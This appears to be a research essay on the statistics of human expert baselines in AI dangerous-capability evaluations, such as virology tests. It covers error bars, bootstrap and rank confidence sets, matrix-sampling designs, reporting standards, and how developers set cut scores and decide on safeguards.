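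GPT-5.5 scored 29.9 points above the virologists' average. If virologists' true accuracies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 points, that puts it at about the 98th percentile of virologists of the kind who took part. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it would be above the 99th. These estimates are higher than the 92% bound because they assume that the best virologists follow the same curve as the rest. The panel included few or none of the best virologists, so its results can't confirm this assumption.

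The same assumption shows that GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist on the panel partly by luck. If observed scores have a standard deviation of 14 to 18 points, between 1.6% and 4.8% of virologists would outscore a model at 52% on their own subsets. The chance that a new panel of 36 would include none of them is then 17% to 55%. SecureBio could repeat the test with an equally good panel and the same model, and report the 97th percentile instead of the 100th.

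### Error from runs, questions and experts

None of this uncertainty appears in the margin of ±0.3 points that SecureBio printed beside GPT-5.5's virology score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a model's score into two parts:

variance of the score = ( *V*(questions) + *V*(answers) / *K* ) / *N*

*N* is the number of questions, and *K* is the number of times the model answers each one. *V*(questions) measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and *V*(answers) measures how much its results vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. Increasing *K* shrinks only the part divided by *K*.

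SecureBio's margin gives a rough estimate of both parts. If ±0.3 points is the standard error from ten runs on 322 questions, *V*(answers) is about 0.03. The two parts add up to about 0.25, the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer at 52% accuracy, so *V*(questions) is about 0.22. GPT-5.5 was evidently almost always right on some questions and almost always wrong on others. The standard error from the choice of questions is √(0.22 / 322), or about 2.6 points. A hundred runs instead of ten would reduce the standard error from repeated runs from 0.3 points to about 0.1, but would not change the 2.6 points from the choice of questions.

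Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the smaller margin is right when people care only about the specific questions on the test, as with a driving exam whose questions are public. Only the variation between runs matters then. Usually people care about the ability behind the score, so the margin also has to account for the choice of questions. This applies to SecureBio's test, because a laboratory assistant would need to handle problems beyond the 322 it contains.

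A test's questions can change between releases. According to Reflection AI, SecureBio's July 2026 release of the virology test has 279 questions, down from 322. But it has 107 text-only questions, six more than the original, so SecureBio did more than delete questions. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only part.

The error from the choice of experts is about as large as the error from the choice of questions. If 36 virologists' scores have a standard deviation of 14 to 18 points, the standard error of their average is that figure divided by √36, or about 2.3 to 3 points.

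| What would change in a repeat | Standard error | Affects |
|---|---|---|
| Ten new runs on the same questions | 0.3 points | GPT-5.5's score |
| 322 new questions of the same kind | about 2.6 points | GPT-5.5's score |
| 36 new virologists with their own subsets | 2.3 to 3.0 points | the experts' average |

Together these give GPT-5.5's 30-point lead over the average expert a standard error of about 4 points, so sampling error can't plausibly explain the lead.

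A comparison with one expert on ten matched items is far less certain. The expert's score has a standard error of about 13 points and the model's about 15. Because both answered the same items, some of the error cancels if they find the same ones hard. Miller gives the formula for the difference, where ρ is the correlation between their results:

standard error = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ SE₁ SE₂ )

The standard error of the difference between a model's score and one expert's is 20 points if ρ, the correlation between their scores across questions, is 0, and 14 points if ρ is 0.5. A 30-point lead over that expert is therefore between 1.5 and 2.1 standard errors. Wang found that language models tend to succeed and fail on similar questions, which makes paired comparisons on the same questions very effective for ranking them. Pairing probably helps less here, because experts and models agree less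 about which questions are hard.

Related questions add to the uncertainty. Reflection AI reports that the 96 questions in World Class Bio belong to 46 scenarios, with one to six questions each. If GPT-5.5 always got every question in a scenario right or every one wrong, the standard error of its 53.2% score would be at least 7.4 points, up from 5.1. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test but raised it by only 10% on another. If the expert who answered two World Class Bio questions got both from the same scenario, the two answers may provide little more information than one.

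Evaluators often overlook these sources of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

### Resampling experts and items together

An analyst who has the full response matrix can measure several of these errors at once with the bootstrap, which treats the data as a stand-in for the population. A computer draws a new sample from the data with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results approximates the standard error.

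Drawing individual answers in this way would be a mistake. Ten answers from one virologist share that virologist's strengths, and several answers to one item share its difficulty, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated answers. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) instead draws a new set of rows (experts) and, separately, a new set of columns (items), and keeps the cells where they meet. If the computer draws an expert twice and an item three times, that expert's answer to that item enters the new data six times (*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects*, 2018). If the expert never answered the item, the cell stays empty.

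Owen derived what each method reports on average. Let *A* be the variance between experts, *B* the variance between items, and *E* what remains in a single answer. Suppose 36 experts each answer ten of the 322 items, assigned at random, with *A* = 0.01, *B* = 0.03 and *E* = 0.13. Dividing each of the following sums by the 360 answers gives the variance of the experts' average:

| | Sum | Standard error |
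|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 10*A* + 2.1*B* + *E* | 2.9 points |
| Drawing individual answers | *A* + *B* + *E* | 2.2 points |
| Drawing experts and items | 12*A* + 4.1*B* + 3*E* | 4.2 points |

Owen shows that resampling rows and columns overstates the error only mildly when each row and column has many answers and *E* does not dominate. Neither condition holds for a panel this sparse, so the method is overcautious here. Subtracting twice the variance in the second row from the variance in the third gives the correct value, but Owen warns that the result can be negative with real data. McCullagh had already proved in 2000 that no bootstrap is exact for tables of this kind. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the approach to more than two factors, so an evaluator could also resample the graders who mark free-form answers.

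For a percentile, the analyst rescores the model against each expert in every new sample. This fails in the most important case, when the model beat everyone on the panel. Every new sample of experts then contains only people it beat, so resampling the experts alone gives an interval from 100% to 100%. The interval has no width because the bootstrap can't produce an expert who wasn't on the panel, so it doesn't show that the percentile is certain. Resampling the items as well lets a few experts overtake the model in some samples, which accounts for luck in the questions but not for absent experts. The simple bound better reflects the uncertainty about those experts.

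Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, report such an interval for a very small panel. They adapted a detective board game into a reasoning test with 11 scored cases and 37 questions. Five computer science undergraduates solved every case for an hourly wage, and the best scorer on each case earned double. GPT-5 scored at the 98th percentile of people, with a 95% interval from 86 to 100 after resampling people, questions and runs. Variation between runs contributed least to the uncertainty.

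A count of five people can't produce a figure like 98% on its own. The interval's lower end is 86%, rather than the simple bound of 55%, because of assumptions in the analysis about people unlike those five students. All five studied the same subject at the same university, so the higher figure is hard to defend as a claim about people in general.

### Confidence sets for ranks

A panel percentile is a rank in another form, and economists have worked out how to attach uncertainty to ranks. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods*, construct a set of ranks that contains the true one with, for example, 95% confidence. The method compares one member of a list with each of the others and counts the clear differences. If *b* others are clearly better and *w* are clearly worse, then on a list of length *L* the true rank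 lies between

*b* + 1 and *L* − *w*

"Clearly" has to mean 95% confidence that all the comparisons hold at once, so each one has to pass a stricter test than it would alone.

In the working-paper version, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with five areas of the United States, ranked by how far children from poor families rise in the income distribution.

| Area | Estimate | Standard error | Estimated rank | 95% confidence set |
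|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 5 | 4 to 5 |

Linton is clearly better than Trenton and Albany is clearly worse, but Gordon and Jordan are too close to Trenton to rank above or below it. Trenton could therefore be anywhere from second to fourth. Jordan resembles an expert who answered only a small part of the test, because its large standard error makes both its own rank and its neighbours' ranks uncertain.

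On real data, the method's results depended heavily on how much information was available. The countries at the top and bottom of PISA's rankings kept fairly definite ranks. When Mogstad and colleagues ranked every area of the United States by income mobility, they could rarely tell whether a given area's mobility was high or low. They also re-examined an experiment that helped families in and around Seattle move to supposedly high-mobility districts, and found that these districts did not have significantly higher mobility than the others. An evaluator who names a panel's "best expert" from ten answers could likewise be picking someone who is no better than the rest.

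The ordinary bootstrap is unreliable for ranks, although PISA's organisers have used it to report a range of ranks for each country. It performs badly when several members of a list are nearly equal, as experts with similar training are likely to be.

When each expert answers only a few items, the method can establish little about how a model compares with any one of them. For example, if a model scores 52% and 30 experts each get two of ten items right, the model leads each expert by 32 points, with a standard error between 14 and 20. With 30 comparisons, a lead has to exceed about 3.1 standard errors to count as clear, so none of them does, and the confidence set for the model's rank runs from 1st to 31st. That is far too pessimistic as a summary, because the model is plainly better than the average of the 30 and so can't be worse than all of them. The method misses this because it looks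 only at pairs and can't combine 30 weak pieces of evidence into one strong one.

More answers per person would help, but the highest-scoring experts, who matter most to the claim, would need to answer by far the most questions. For an expert who scores 22%, the comparison with the model becomes clear after about 44 questions if their results are uncorrelated, and after about 31 if the correlation is 0.3. For an expert who scores 40%, it takes about 315 questions with no correlation, nearly the whole virology test.

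Small samples also limit these methods. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes software whose general version relies on estimates being approximately normal, a requirement that ten right-or-wrong answers barely meet. The software includes an exact method for small samples, but only for polls in which each respondent picks one option. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) proposes confidence sets that hold in small samples for a broader class of models.

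A confidence set for a rank concerns only the people on the list. If the comparisons showed that a model was clearly better than all 30 members of a random panel, an analyst would still need the bound of 90% to say anything about the profession. The comparisons and the bound each have a 5% chance of error, so the analyst could say with 90% confidence that the model is better than at least 90% of experts.

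## Designing and reporting a baseline that can bear the claim

An evaluator can't expect 60 specialists to answer every question, but can decide in advance which answers will be missing, as school surveys do. The mathematics test for eighth-graders in the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has about 150 items and would take a pupil around five hours, so each pupil gets only about an hour's worth (Jewsbury, Jia and Gonzalez, 2024, *Considerations for the use of plausible values in large-scale assessments*). Statisticians call this matrix sampling, because the survey samples both the rows and the columns of the response matrix.

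The idea of giving each person only part of a test dates from the 1950s. Gonzalez and Rutkowski's *Principles of multiple matrix booklet designs and parameter recovery in large-scale assessments* reviews early studies which found that small sets of items, spread over many people, often estimate a group's average well. It also mentions an experiment in which researchers mailed school principals either a full questionnaire or part of it, and significantly more principals returned the shorter one. If virologists behave similarly, short subsets might also attract some of the leading specialists who would refuse a longer test.

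### Balanced blocks

Surveys usually group items into blocks and give each person a form made up of a few blocks. In a balanced incomplete block design, every block appears equally often in each position on a form and shares a form with every other block equally often, according to *Student Test Form and Booklet Block Design* from NCES, the US agency that runs NAEP. Gonzalez and Rutkowski describe a design with seven blocks, A to G, and seven forms. Form 1 contains blocks A, B and D. Each later form replaces every letter with the next one, and G with A, so form 2 contains B, C and E. The table shows which form has each block first, second and third.

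| Block | Comes first on form | Comes second on form | Comes third on form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| G | 7 | 6 | 4 |

Each pair of blocks appears together on exactly one form, and any two forms share exactly one block. If each block has ten items, the test has 70, each expert answers 30, and any two experts answer at least ten of the same items. With 60 experts, each item gets about 26 answers. But covering all 322 virology items would require 46 items per block, and each expert would have to spend 35 to 69 hours answering 138 items.

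Assigning test forms at random ensures that which questions a person isn't given doesn't depend on what they know. The forms may still differ in difficulty, so PISA compares pupils using item response theory (IRT) instead of the percentage of questions they got right, as OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) explains.

### Why surveys report on groups

Matrix sampling makes estimates for individuals less precise. NAEP doesn't give pupils enough items for reliable individual scores, according to NCES's *Estimation of Population and Student Group Distributions*. International surveys also always report on groups, according to *Large-Scale Assessments in International Contexts* (Braun and Kirsch, 2025). "Better than every expert" is a claim about individuals, so a baseline built like a school survey is poorly suited to testing it. Such a baseline is better for estimating the experts' average,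 or the share of experts less able than a model.

Estimating that share takes care because it depends on how widely ability varies. Von Davier, Gonzalez and Mislevy illustrate the problem with basketball in *What are plausible values and why are they useful?* They simulated ten free throws by each of 20 players from a school where players make 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The last column below adds a hypothetical rival who makes 65%, and assumes each distribution is normal around 50%.

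| Measure of each player's skill | Standard deviation | Share of players below the rival |
|---|---|---|
| True long-run success rate | 9.5 points | 94% |
| Share of ten throws made | 17.6 points | 80% |
| Best single estimate | 5.0 points | 99.9% |
| Plausible values | about 10 points | 93% |

Raw scores vary too much because luck adds to the real differences between players. The posterior mean is the best single estimate for each player, but it shrinks towards the school's 50% and makes the players look too alike. A plausible value is a random draw from a player's posterior distribution, and using these draws restores the variation lost in the posterior means.

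Mislevy (1991), in *Randomization-Based Inference about Latent Variables from Complex Samples*, developed this method for abilities that a survey can't observe directly. An evaluator could apply it to an expert panel by fitting an IRT model, drawing an ability for each expert and calculating the share of experts below the model being tested. Repeating this *K* times and averaging the shares gives the estimate. Its variance is

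*W* + (1 + 1/*K*) *B*

*W* is the average sampling variance of the share within a set of draws, and *B* is the variance of the share between sets. NAEP draws 20 values per pupil, according to NCES's *Using Population-Structure Model Parameters to Create Plausible Values*.

Plausible values are unsuitable as scores for individuals. In the basketball example, a player who makes six throws out of ten has an expected success rate of 53% at this school but 67% at a stronger one. Taking the school into account is reasonable when describing schools, but it is unfair when judging players. An evaluator comparing specialties also has to include specialty in the model that generates the values, or the comparison may be biased.

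Surveys have far more data than any expert panel. PISA 2022, for example, asked most countries for a sample of about 6,300 pupils. With 60 experts, any estimate of how many are very strong would depend largely on the assumed shape of the distribution. If the AI model outscored every expert, the simple bound based on panel size would still be the safer figure.

### A design for 60 experts

Suppose an evaluator recruits 60 experts and gives each 30 items. Ten are anchor items that everyone answers, and the evaluator picks the other 20 at random for each expert. At 15 to 30 minutes an item, each expert works for 7.5 to 15 hours, or 450 to 900 hours for the whole panel. The evaluator can spread the panel's 1,800 answers over all 322 virology items or concentrate them on 120.

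| | 322 items | 120 items |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per anchor item | 60 | 60 |
| Answers per other item | about 4 | about 11 |
| Standard error of an anchor's difficulty | 0.3 logits | 0.3 logits |
| Standard error of another item's difficulty | 1.1 logits | 0.7 logits |
| Standard error of one expert's ability | 0.4 logits | 0.4 logits |
| Standard error of the experts' average accuracy | 2.0 points | 2.5 points |

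These are approximate best cases for experts who get 30% right. The last row assumes a variance of 0.01 between experts, 0.04 between items and 0.16 within single answers, and gives every item equal weight.

The larger pool gives a better estimate of the experts' average and covers more of virology. The smaller pool gives a more accurate estimate of each item's difficulty, which helps when comparing experts who answered different items or checking whether an item is unusually hard for people compared with models. Gonzalez and Rutkowski recovered item difficulties almost perfectly in a simulation, but even their sparsest design had about 570 answers per item.

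The anchors receive a third of all answers but make up only 3% of the larger pool, and Gonzalez and Rutkowski point out that placing one block on every form makes estimates for the other blocks less precise. A plain average of all answers would also give the anchors too much weight. If they were 10 points easier than the other items, the experts' average on the larger pool would come out 3 points too high. Ten anchors are also only half the traditional minimum of 20.

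A balanced design needs fewer answers. An evaluator could divide 117 items into 13 blocks of nine and arrange them on 26 forms of three blocks, so that each pair of blocks appears together on exactly one form. If two experts took each form, 52 experts would give every item 12 answers, slightly more than the 11 in the anchor design. The total would be 1,404 answers instead of 1,800. However, no item would have an answer from every expert, so the evaluator could not compare all the experts directly on the same items.

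Neither design allows strong comparisons with individual experts. On 30 items, a 30-percentage-point lead over one expert is about 2.5 standard errors if their results are uncorrelated, which isn't enough when an analyst makes 60 such comparisons at once. A second round could retest the ten highest scorers, who matter most to the claim, on 60 new items each. This would take another 150 to 300 hours. If the evaluator scored them only on the new items, anyone who had been lucky in the first round would probably score lower. An IRT analysis should include both rounds, because the first round determined who took the second.

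Even sixty new items would not be enough to distinguish every strong expert from the model. If an expert got 40% right and the model got 52%, the 12-point difference would have a standard error of about 9 points. The evaluator could then report the comparison as inconclusive instead of counting it as a win for the model.

### Keeping specialists on their own topics

The evaluator can draw most of each expert's items from the expert's own specialty and use the anchors to connect the topics. If items were drawn at random from the whole test, an imaging specialist would get many questions about cell culture. Suppose the 120 items cover four topics equally, with 15 specialists in each. The evaluator chooses ten anchors, two or three from each topic, and draws each expert's other 20 items at random from that expert's specialty. About 22 of each expert's 30 items are then on topic, and each non-anchor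 item still gets about 11 answers.

If experts get 30% right on their own topic and 14% elsewhere, a comparison of two groups of specialists based on the anchors has a standard error of about 0.3 logits. This assumes that every group has the same advantage on its own topic. Large violations of that assumption would be visible in the anchor answers, but smaller ones could go undetected with only two or three anchors per topic.

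Researchers should use the off-topic answers to connect the topics but exclude them from the specialists' own scores. Including them would lower the experts' average from 30% to about 26% and make a model equally good at all four topics look better by comparison. Reporting both averages separately would also show how much lower experts score outside their specialty, which SecureBio's tailored subsets can't show.

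Some topics may be too far apart for one specialist to attempt both. NCES also describes partially balanced designs, in which some pairs of blocks can appear together more often than others. An evaluator could pair related specialties more often, as long as enough experts connect each specialty to another and no group is left isolated. In another precedent, PISA's 2022 mathematics test adapted to pupils' answers but assigned a random 25% of pupils to a path that didn't, so that items would get answers from pupils of widely varying ability.

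The evaluator should also record each expert's main research area before showing them any questions, so that the area they name can't depend on which answers they know. Randomly selecting each expert's questions from within that area then makes the unanswered ones missing at random for that topic.

### What evaluators report now

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on research about measurement and AI evaluation to develop recommendations for designing, running and reporting a human baseline. They turned these into a checklist and used it to review 115 human baselines. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably.

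*STREAM (ChemBio)* cites work by Wei and colleagues on several problems with human baselines. Panels are often too small, and reports claim that a model is above the human average without defining how expert the humans were. Evaluators also sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money, which makes the results less comparable. Wei and colleagues recommend choosing the panel size with a power calculation, which estimates how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

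*HumanVQA* (2026) includes a narrower audit of 101 reports on benchmarks that ask models about images. Of these, 49 included a human baseline and 47 gave a human score, but only one stated a time limit for the people. Without a stated limit, readers can't tell how long people had to answer.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets two levels of requirements for human baselines. A report must at least give the number of participants, their qualifications and suitable summary scores. For full credit, it must also describe recruitment, give the uncertainty in the human scores and disclose important differences between the human test and the model's, such as whether experts answered only questions in their field or a random subset. Two of the standard's co-authors work at SecureBio. In 2025, Reed and colleagues checked three developers' reports against the standard and found that developers gave many details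 inconsistently and that a few details appeared in none of the reports.

SecureBio has published principles for its own assessments, based partly on an AI Evaluator Forum standard that it helped develop. It discloses its funding and never accepts payment that depends on the results. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from a report, but they can't have unfavourable findings removed. SecureBio also discloses which tools and settings it used, keeps some questions entirely private to check for leaks, and publishes corrections.

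These are strong protections against pressure from developers and against models training on the test, but they concern the model's side of the comparison and include no specific rule for reporting on the experts. SecureBio already promises enough detail for readers to interpret its results. For a claim about every expert, that detail should include who the experts were and which questions each of them answered.

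### What a reader needs to check the claim

| Information | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Panel size, qualifications and recruitment | Which profession the result describes, and how far it extends beyond the panel |
| Number of items each expert answered | Whether a high or low score could easily be luck |
| Rule for assigning items | Whether gaps depend on chance, specialty or the experts' own choices |
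| Exclusions and minimum number of items | Whether "every expert" leaves anyone out |
| Time limits and permitted aids | Whether people and models worked under comparable conditions |
| Separate codes for skipped, unreached and unassigned items | How counting blanks differently would change the scores |
| Response matrix without names | Whether the published averages and percentiles are right, and how they change under other assumptions |

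The report should give the number of items for each expert separately, because an average of 20 could hide someone who answered only two.

An evaluator should also set the exclusion rule before seeing any scores. PISA counts a pupil as a respondent if the pupil answered more than half of the assigned items, or at least one item plus one background question about possessions at home. A rule based only on the share of assigned items answered would have kept the World Class Bio expert if SecureBio had assigned that expert only two questions. An expert baseline therefore also needs an absolute minimum, such as ten answers. The report should give the percentile both with and without the excluded experts.

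Outsiders can use the response matrix to look for problems the evaluator missed. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how to find suspicious items without reading them. Under the Rasch model, test takers who get one item right should be at least as likely as others to get another right. An item that strong test takers tend to miss and weak ones tend to get right may therefore have a wrong answer key. Four expert answers per item are too few for this check, so the matrix would also need results from many AI models.

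Some problems are visible only with more information about the items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examined 1,000 simple deduction questions that all asked which animal another animal fears. The questions fell into three groups, largely according to the right answer, such as "wolf" or "sheep", so the models' scores partly reflected which animals they tended to name. For a virology test, labelling each question by broad topic and whether it uses an image would allow some checks of this kind without revealing the questions.

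### Cost, secrecy and privacy

A panel that works for 450 to 900 hours is expensive, but many claims don't need one. To compare a model with the average expert, an evaluator could ask 12 experts to answer ten different items each, which would take 30 to 60 hours in total. Under the assumptions used above, their average score would have a standard error of about 5 points. That is enough to establish a 30-point lead over the average expert, but a useful claim about the best expert would need the larger panel.

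An evaluator can also reuse the experts' answers for every new model. If some questions leak or turn out to be faulty, the answers to the others remain usable, provided the evaluator has kept the matrix and not just the averages. Publishing the data adds relatively little cost, because the answers only need checking and formatting.

The need to keep questions secret is a stronger objection, and it is why SecureBio publishes only summary statistics. Even a matrix without question text could help a developer who has seen some of the questions, because the developer could match its model's pattern of right and wrong answers to those questions.

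A much smaller release would avoid most of this risk. For each expert, the evaluator could publish a random code, the number of items answered, the number the expert got right and the average number the model got right on the same items. Anyone could then recalculate the panel percentile, try a different minimum number of items and see how much the result depends on a single expert. A developer would learn little about any particular question. This release wouldn't let outsiders fit an IRT model or check individual items, but an independent auditor could do both with the full matrix and publish the findings. *STREAM (ChemBio)* similarly recommends that a third party see sensitive details and provide a statement for the report. Evaluators could also release the full matrix once they retire the test.

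Experts may object to publishing their results even without names, because colleagues might recognise, for example, the only imaging specialist with 25 years' experience in a panel of 60 virologists. School surveys routinely release a record for each participant, but one pupil is hard to find among thousands. The evaluator can replace exact details with broad categories, such as "more than ten years", and merge any category with fewer than five people. It should also ask for consent to a specific form of release when it recruits the experts. For some small specialties, no public version may be safe, in which case only the auditor should see the individual rows.

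## Which decisions can rest on an expert percentile

A well-designed baseline can show where a model ranks among experts, but deciding what to do about that rank requires a cut score, the score at which the decision changes. Examination boards need a cut score to license nurses or electricians, and they usually don't take it from a ranking.

### How examiners set a cut score

One common procedure is the Angoff method, which the psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. Judges who know the profession imagine a borderline candidate, someone only just competent enough to pass. For each item, every judge estimates the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. The board adds up each judge's estimates and averages the totals. In this invented example, three judges rate a test with four items:

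| Item | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 40% | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| 4 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Expected right answers | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The borderline candidate would get 1.8 of the four items right, so the cut score is 45%. Because the judges disagree, the cut score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which a real board would reduce by using more judges.

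This cut score stays the same whether everyone passes or nobody does. By contrast, about a fifth of any panel scores above its 80th percentile, however good or bad the panel is. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the 80th percentile of SecureBio's panel is about 31%, so an expert at that level got more than two-thirds of the questions wrong. We can't tell from the ranking whether a model that matches this expert is good enough to guide someone through an experiment.

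An evaluator could adapt Angoff's method by asking judges to imagine an adviser just useful enough to get a beginner through a laboratory task. The judges would probably find this hard, because few biologists have watched a beginner succeed or fail with an AI adviser, whereas nursing examiners have met many borderline nurses.

### How developers use expert scores

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its biology thresholds by what a model could help someone do. A model reaches the High level if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance is compared with what the tools available in 2021 could provide. A model reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out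 the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Neither definition mentions an expert percentile. OpenAI uses percentiles in what it calls indicative thresholds, which are test scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a level. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the results with other evidence, such as how sound the tests are. It can decide that the model has or hasn't reached the level, or ask for deeper research. An expert percentile is therefore only one input to the decision.

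For example, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares OpenAI's models with experts on four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI used the same cut scores for GPT-6 Astra in September.

| Test | Cut score | Source of the cut score | Best GPT-5.6 model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 80th percentile of 36 experts | 55.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
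| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 experts | 43.5% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | Most common expert answer to each question | 84.1% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 experts | 48.0% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The 84.1% also counts refusals as right answers. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the GPT-5.6 models as High because they passed three of the four cut scores, but added that laboratory studies might change this conclusion. It did the same for Astra.

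Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions on the tacit knowledge test correctly, which is below the cut score of 48. It passed only because OpenAI also counted 16 refusals as correct answers. Counting refusals this way is sensible for a developer who wants to avoid underestimating a dangerous ability, but it would be misleading in a claim about the model's knowledge.

The experts' cut scores are uncertain too. The third-best of 12 experts is at roughly the 80th percentile of the panel, but if the 12 were a random sample, that person could be anywhere from the 52nd to the 95th percentile of the profession. The virology cut score of 31% also doesn't use matched subsets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed it with 33.6% on the whole test, but on matched subsets it outscored only 75% of the panel.

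OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) relies less on human scores. The model is a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training for the life sciences, available only to organisations OpenAI has approved. OpenAI rated it High, as it had GPT-5.5, without citing any expert's score in the text. OpenAI set cut scores of 50% and 80% for two tests of biological design. In the GPT-5.6 card a month later, it set them at 30% and 90%, based on a survey of 20 outside experts and its own specialists' judgement.

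These cut scores are closer to Angoff's approach than a percentile is, because the experts judged what level would matter instead of taking the test. But OpenAI gave much the same reason for 50% as for 30%: errors compound over a long project, so each step needs a fairly high success rate. That reason supports a high cut score but not a particular number. The change made no practical difference, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and 13.7% on the two tests, below either cut score. OpenAI retired both tests in September. It consulted 14 outside experts on cut scores for three replacements and acknowledged that the scores were difficult to set.

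Other developers' thresholds also describe help to people. The comparable threshold in the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain such weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the matching safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework defined its level by the extra harm that people with low to medium resources could cause with a model's help, and used earlier alert thresholds to leave time for a response. Both companies used test results as evidence of whether a model had reached the threshold, and no expert percentile triggered the decision by itself.

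### Acting on a probability

All of these companies have been willing to act before they are sure. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks for a user, as High in biology although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could give novices that kind of help. Fortune (2025) reported in July that it was OpenAI's first product with a High rating for biological risk.

A simple rule from decision theory shows when this is reasonable. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *N* the cost of acting needlessly, and *F* the cost of failing to act when the model has crossed it. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*N*, and the expected cost of not acting is *pF*. Acting is cheaper when

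*p* > *N* / (*N* + *F*)

If needless action causes a loss of 1 and failure to act when needed causes a loss *F* of 9, the developer should act when the probability that action is needed exceeds 10%. Only the ratio of the losses matters, so the developer doesn't have to estimate the absolute size of either. *F* should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If the available safeguards are so weak that *F* is 4 instead of 9, the cutoff rises to 20%.

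The rule also shows when more research is worth paying for. At *p* = 10%, acting and not acting both have an expected cost of 0.9, so a study that settled the question would be worth up to 0.9, almost as much as needless safeguards would cost. At *p* = 60%, acting has an expected cost of 0.4, so the same study would be worth at most 0.4.

### Safeguards, reassurance and replacement

The table applies the rule to three decisions, with illustrative costs.

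| Decision | *p* is the probability that | Cost of acting needlessly | Cost of failing to act | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards | the model gives novices meaningful help | 1 | 9 | act above 10% |
| Declare the model safe | the model gives novices meaningful help | 1 | 9 | declare it safe only below 10% |
| Replace a specialist with the model | the model is at least as good on the work in question | 9 | 1 | replace above 90% |

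Exact equating hardly matters for a decision to add safeguards if the model's lead is large. GPT-5.5 would be about as likely to help novices at the 92nd percentile of virologists as above the 99th. OpenAI scored GPT-5.6 Sol on 350 virology questions, while the cut score comes from experts who each answered some of 322 questions. If the 322 are among the 350, the model's score on them would be lowest if it got all 28 of the others right. That score would be 51.6%, compared with 55.5% on all 350, and still about 20 points above the cut score.

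Declaring a model safe because it scores below the experts is much harder to justify. The threshold concerns novices, who can benefit from an adviser worse than an expert. Novices with only the internet scored 5.1% on the virology test, so a model that scored 15% would be well below the average virologist but right about three times as often as the people it might help. Recruiting better virologists would also raise the cut score, perversely making the same model look safer. Because SecureBio's tailored questions favour the experts, beating them is stronger evidence of a model's ability, but scoring below them is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

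A low score can also reflect poor prompting or missing tools, so OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do. On ProtocolQA, Astra scored 45.4% even with its refusals counted as right, compared with the experts' 54%. With 108 questions, the standard error of Astra's score is about 5 points, so the gap is less than two standard errors, even before allowing for error in a cut score from 19 people. When a score is this close to the cut, a small difference in question difficulty could change the result. Exact equating would correct for that difference, but it wouldn't show that a model scoring below the experts is unable to help a novice. The framework still lets the Safety Advisory Group conclude that a model is below High if its scores stay under the indicative thresholds. The reliability of that conclusion depends on how well those scores predict the help a model can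 give novices.

When a laboratory is deciding whether to replace a specialist, the more harmful mistake is instead to choose the model wrongly. Relying on a worse adviser may lose the laboratory months of work, while keeping a specialist needlessly wastes only a salary or a consulting fee. Suppose a model scores 52%, a strong specialist scores 40%, and the 12-point difference has a standard error of 9, as in the retest of 60 questions described earlier. With no other information about either, the probability that the model is better is about 91%, just above the cutoff. If the model answered different questions that were easier by 2 points, correcting for this reduces its lead to 10 points and the probability to 87%, so the laboratory should keep the specialist.

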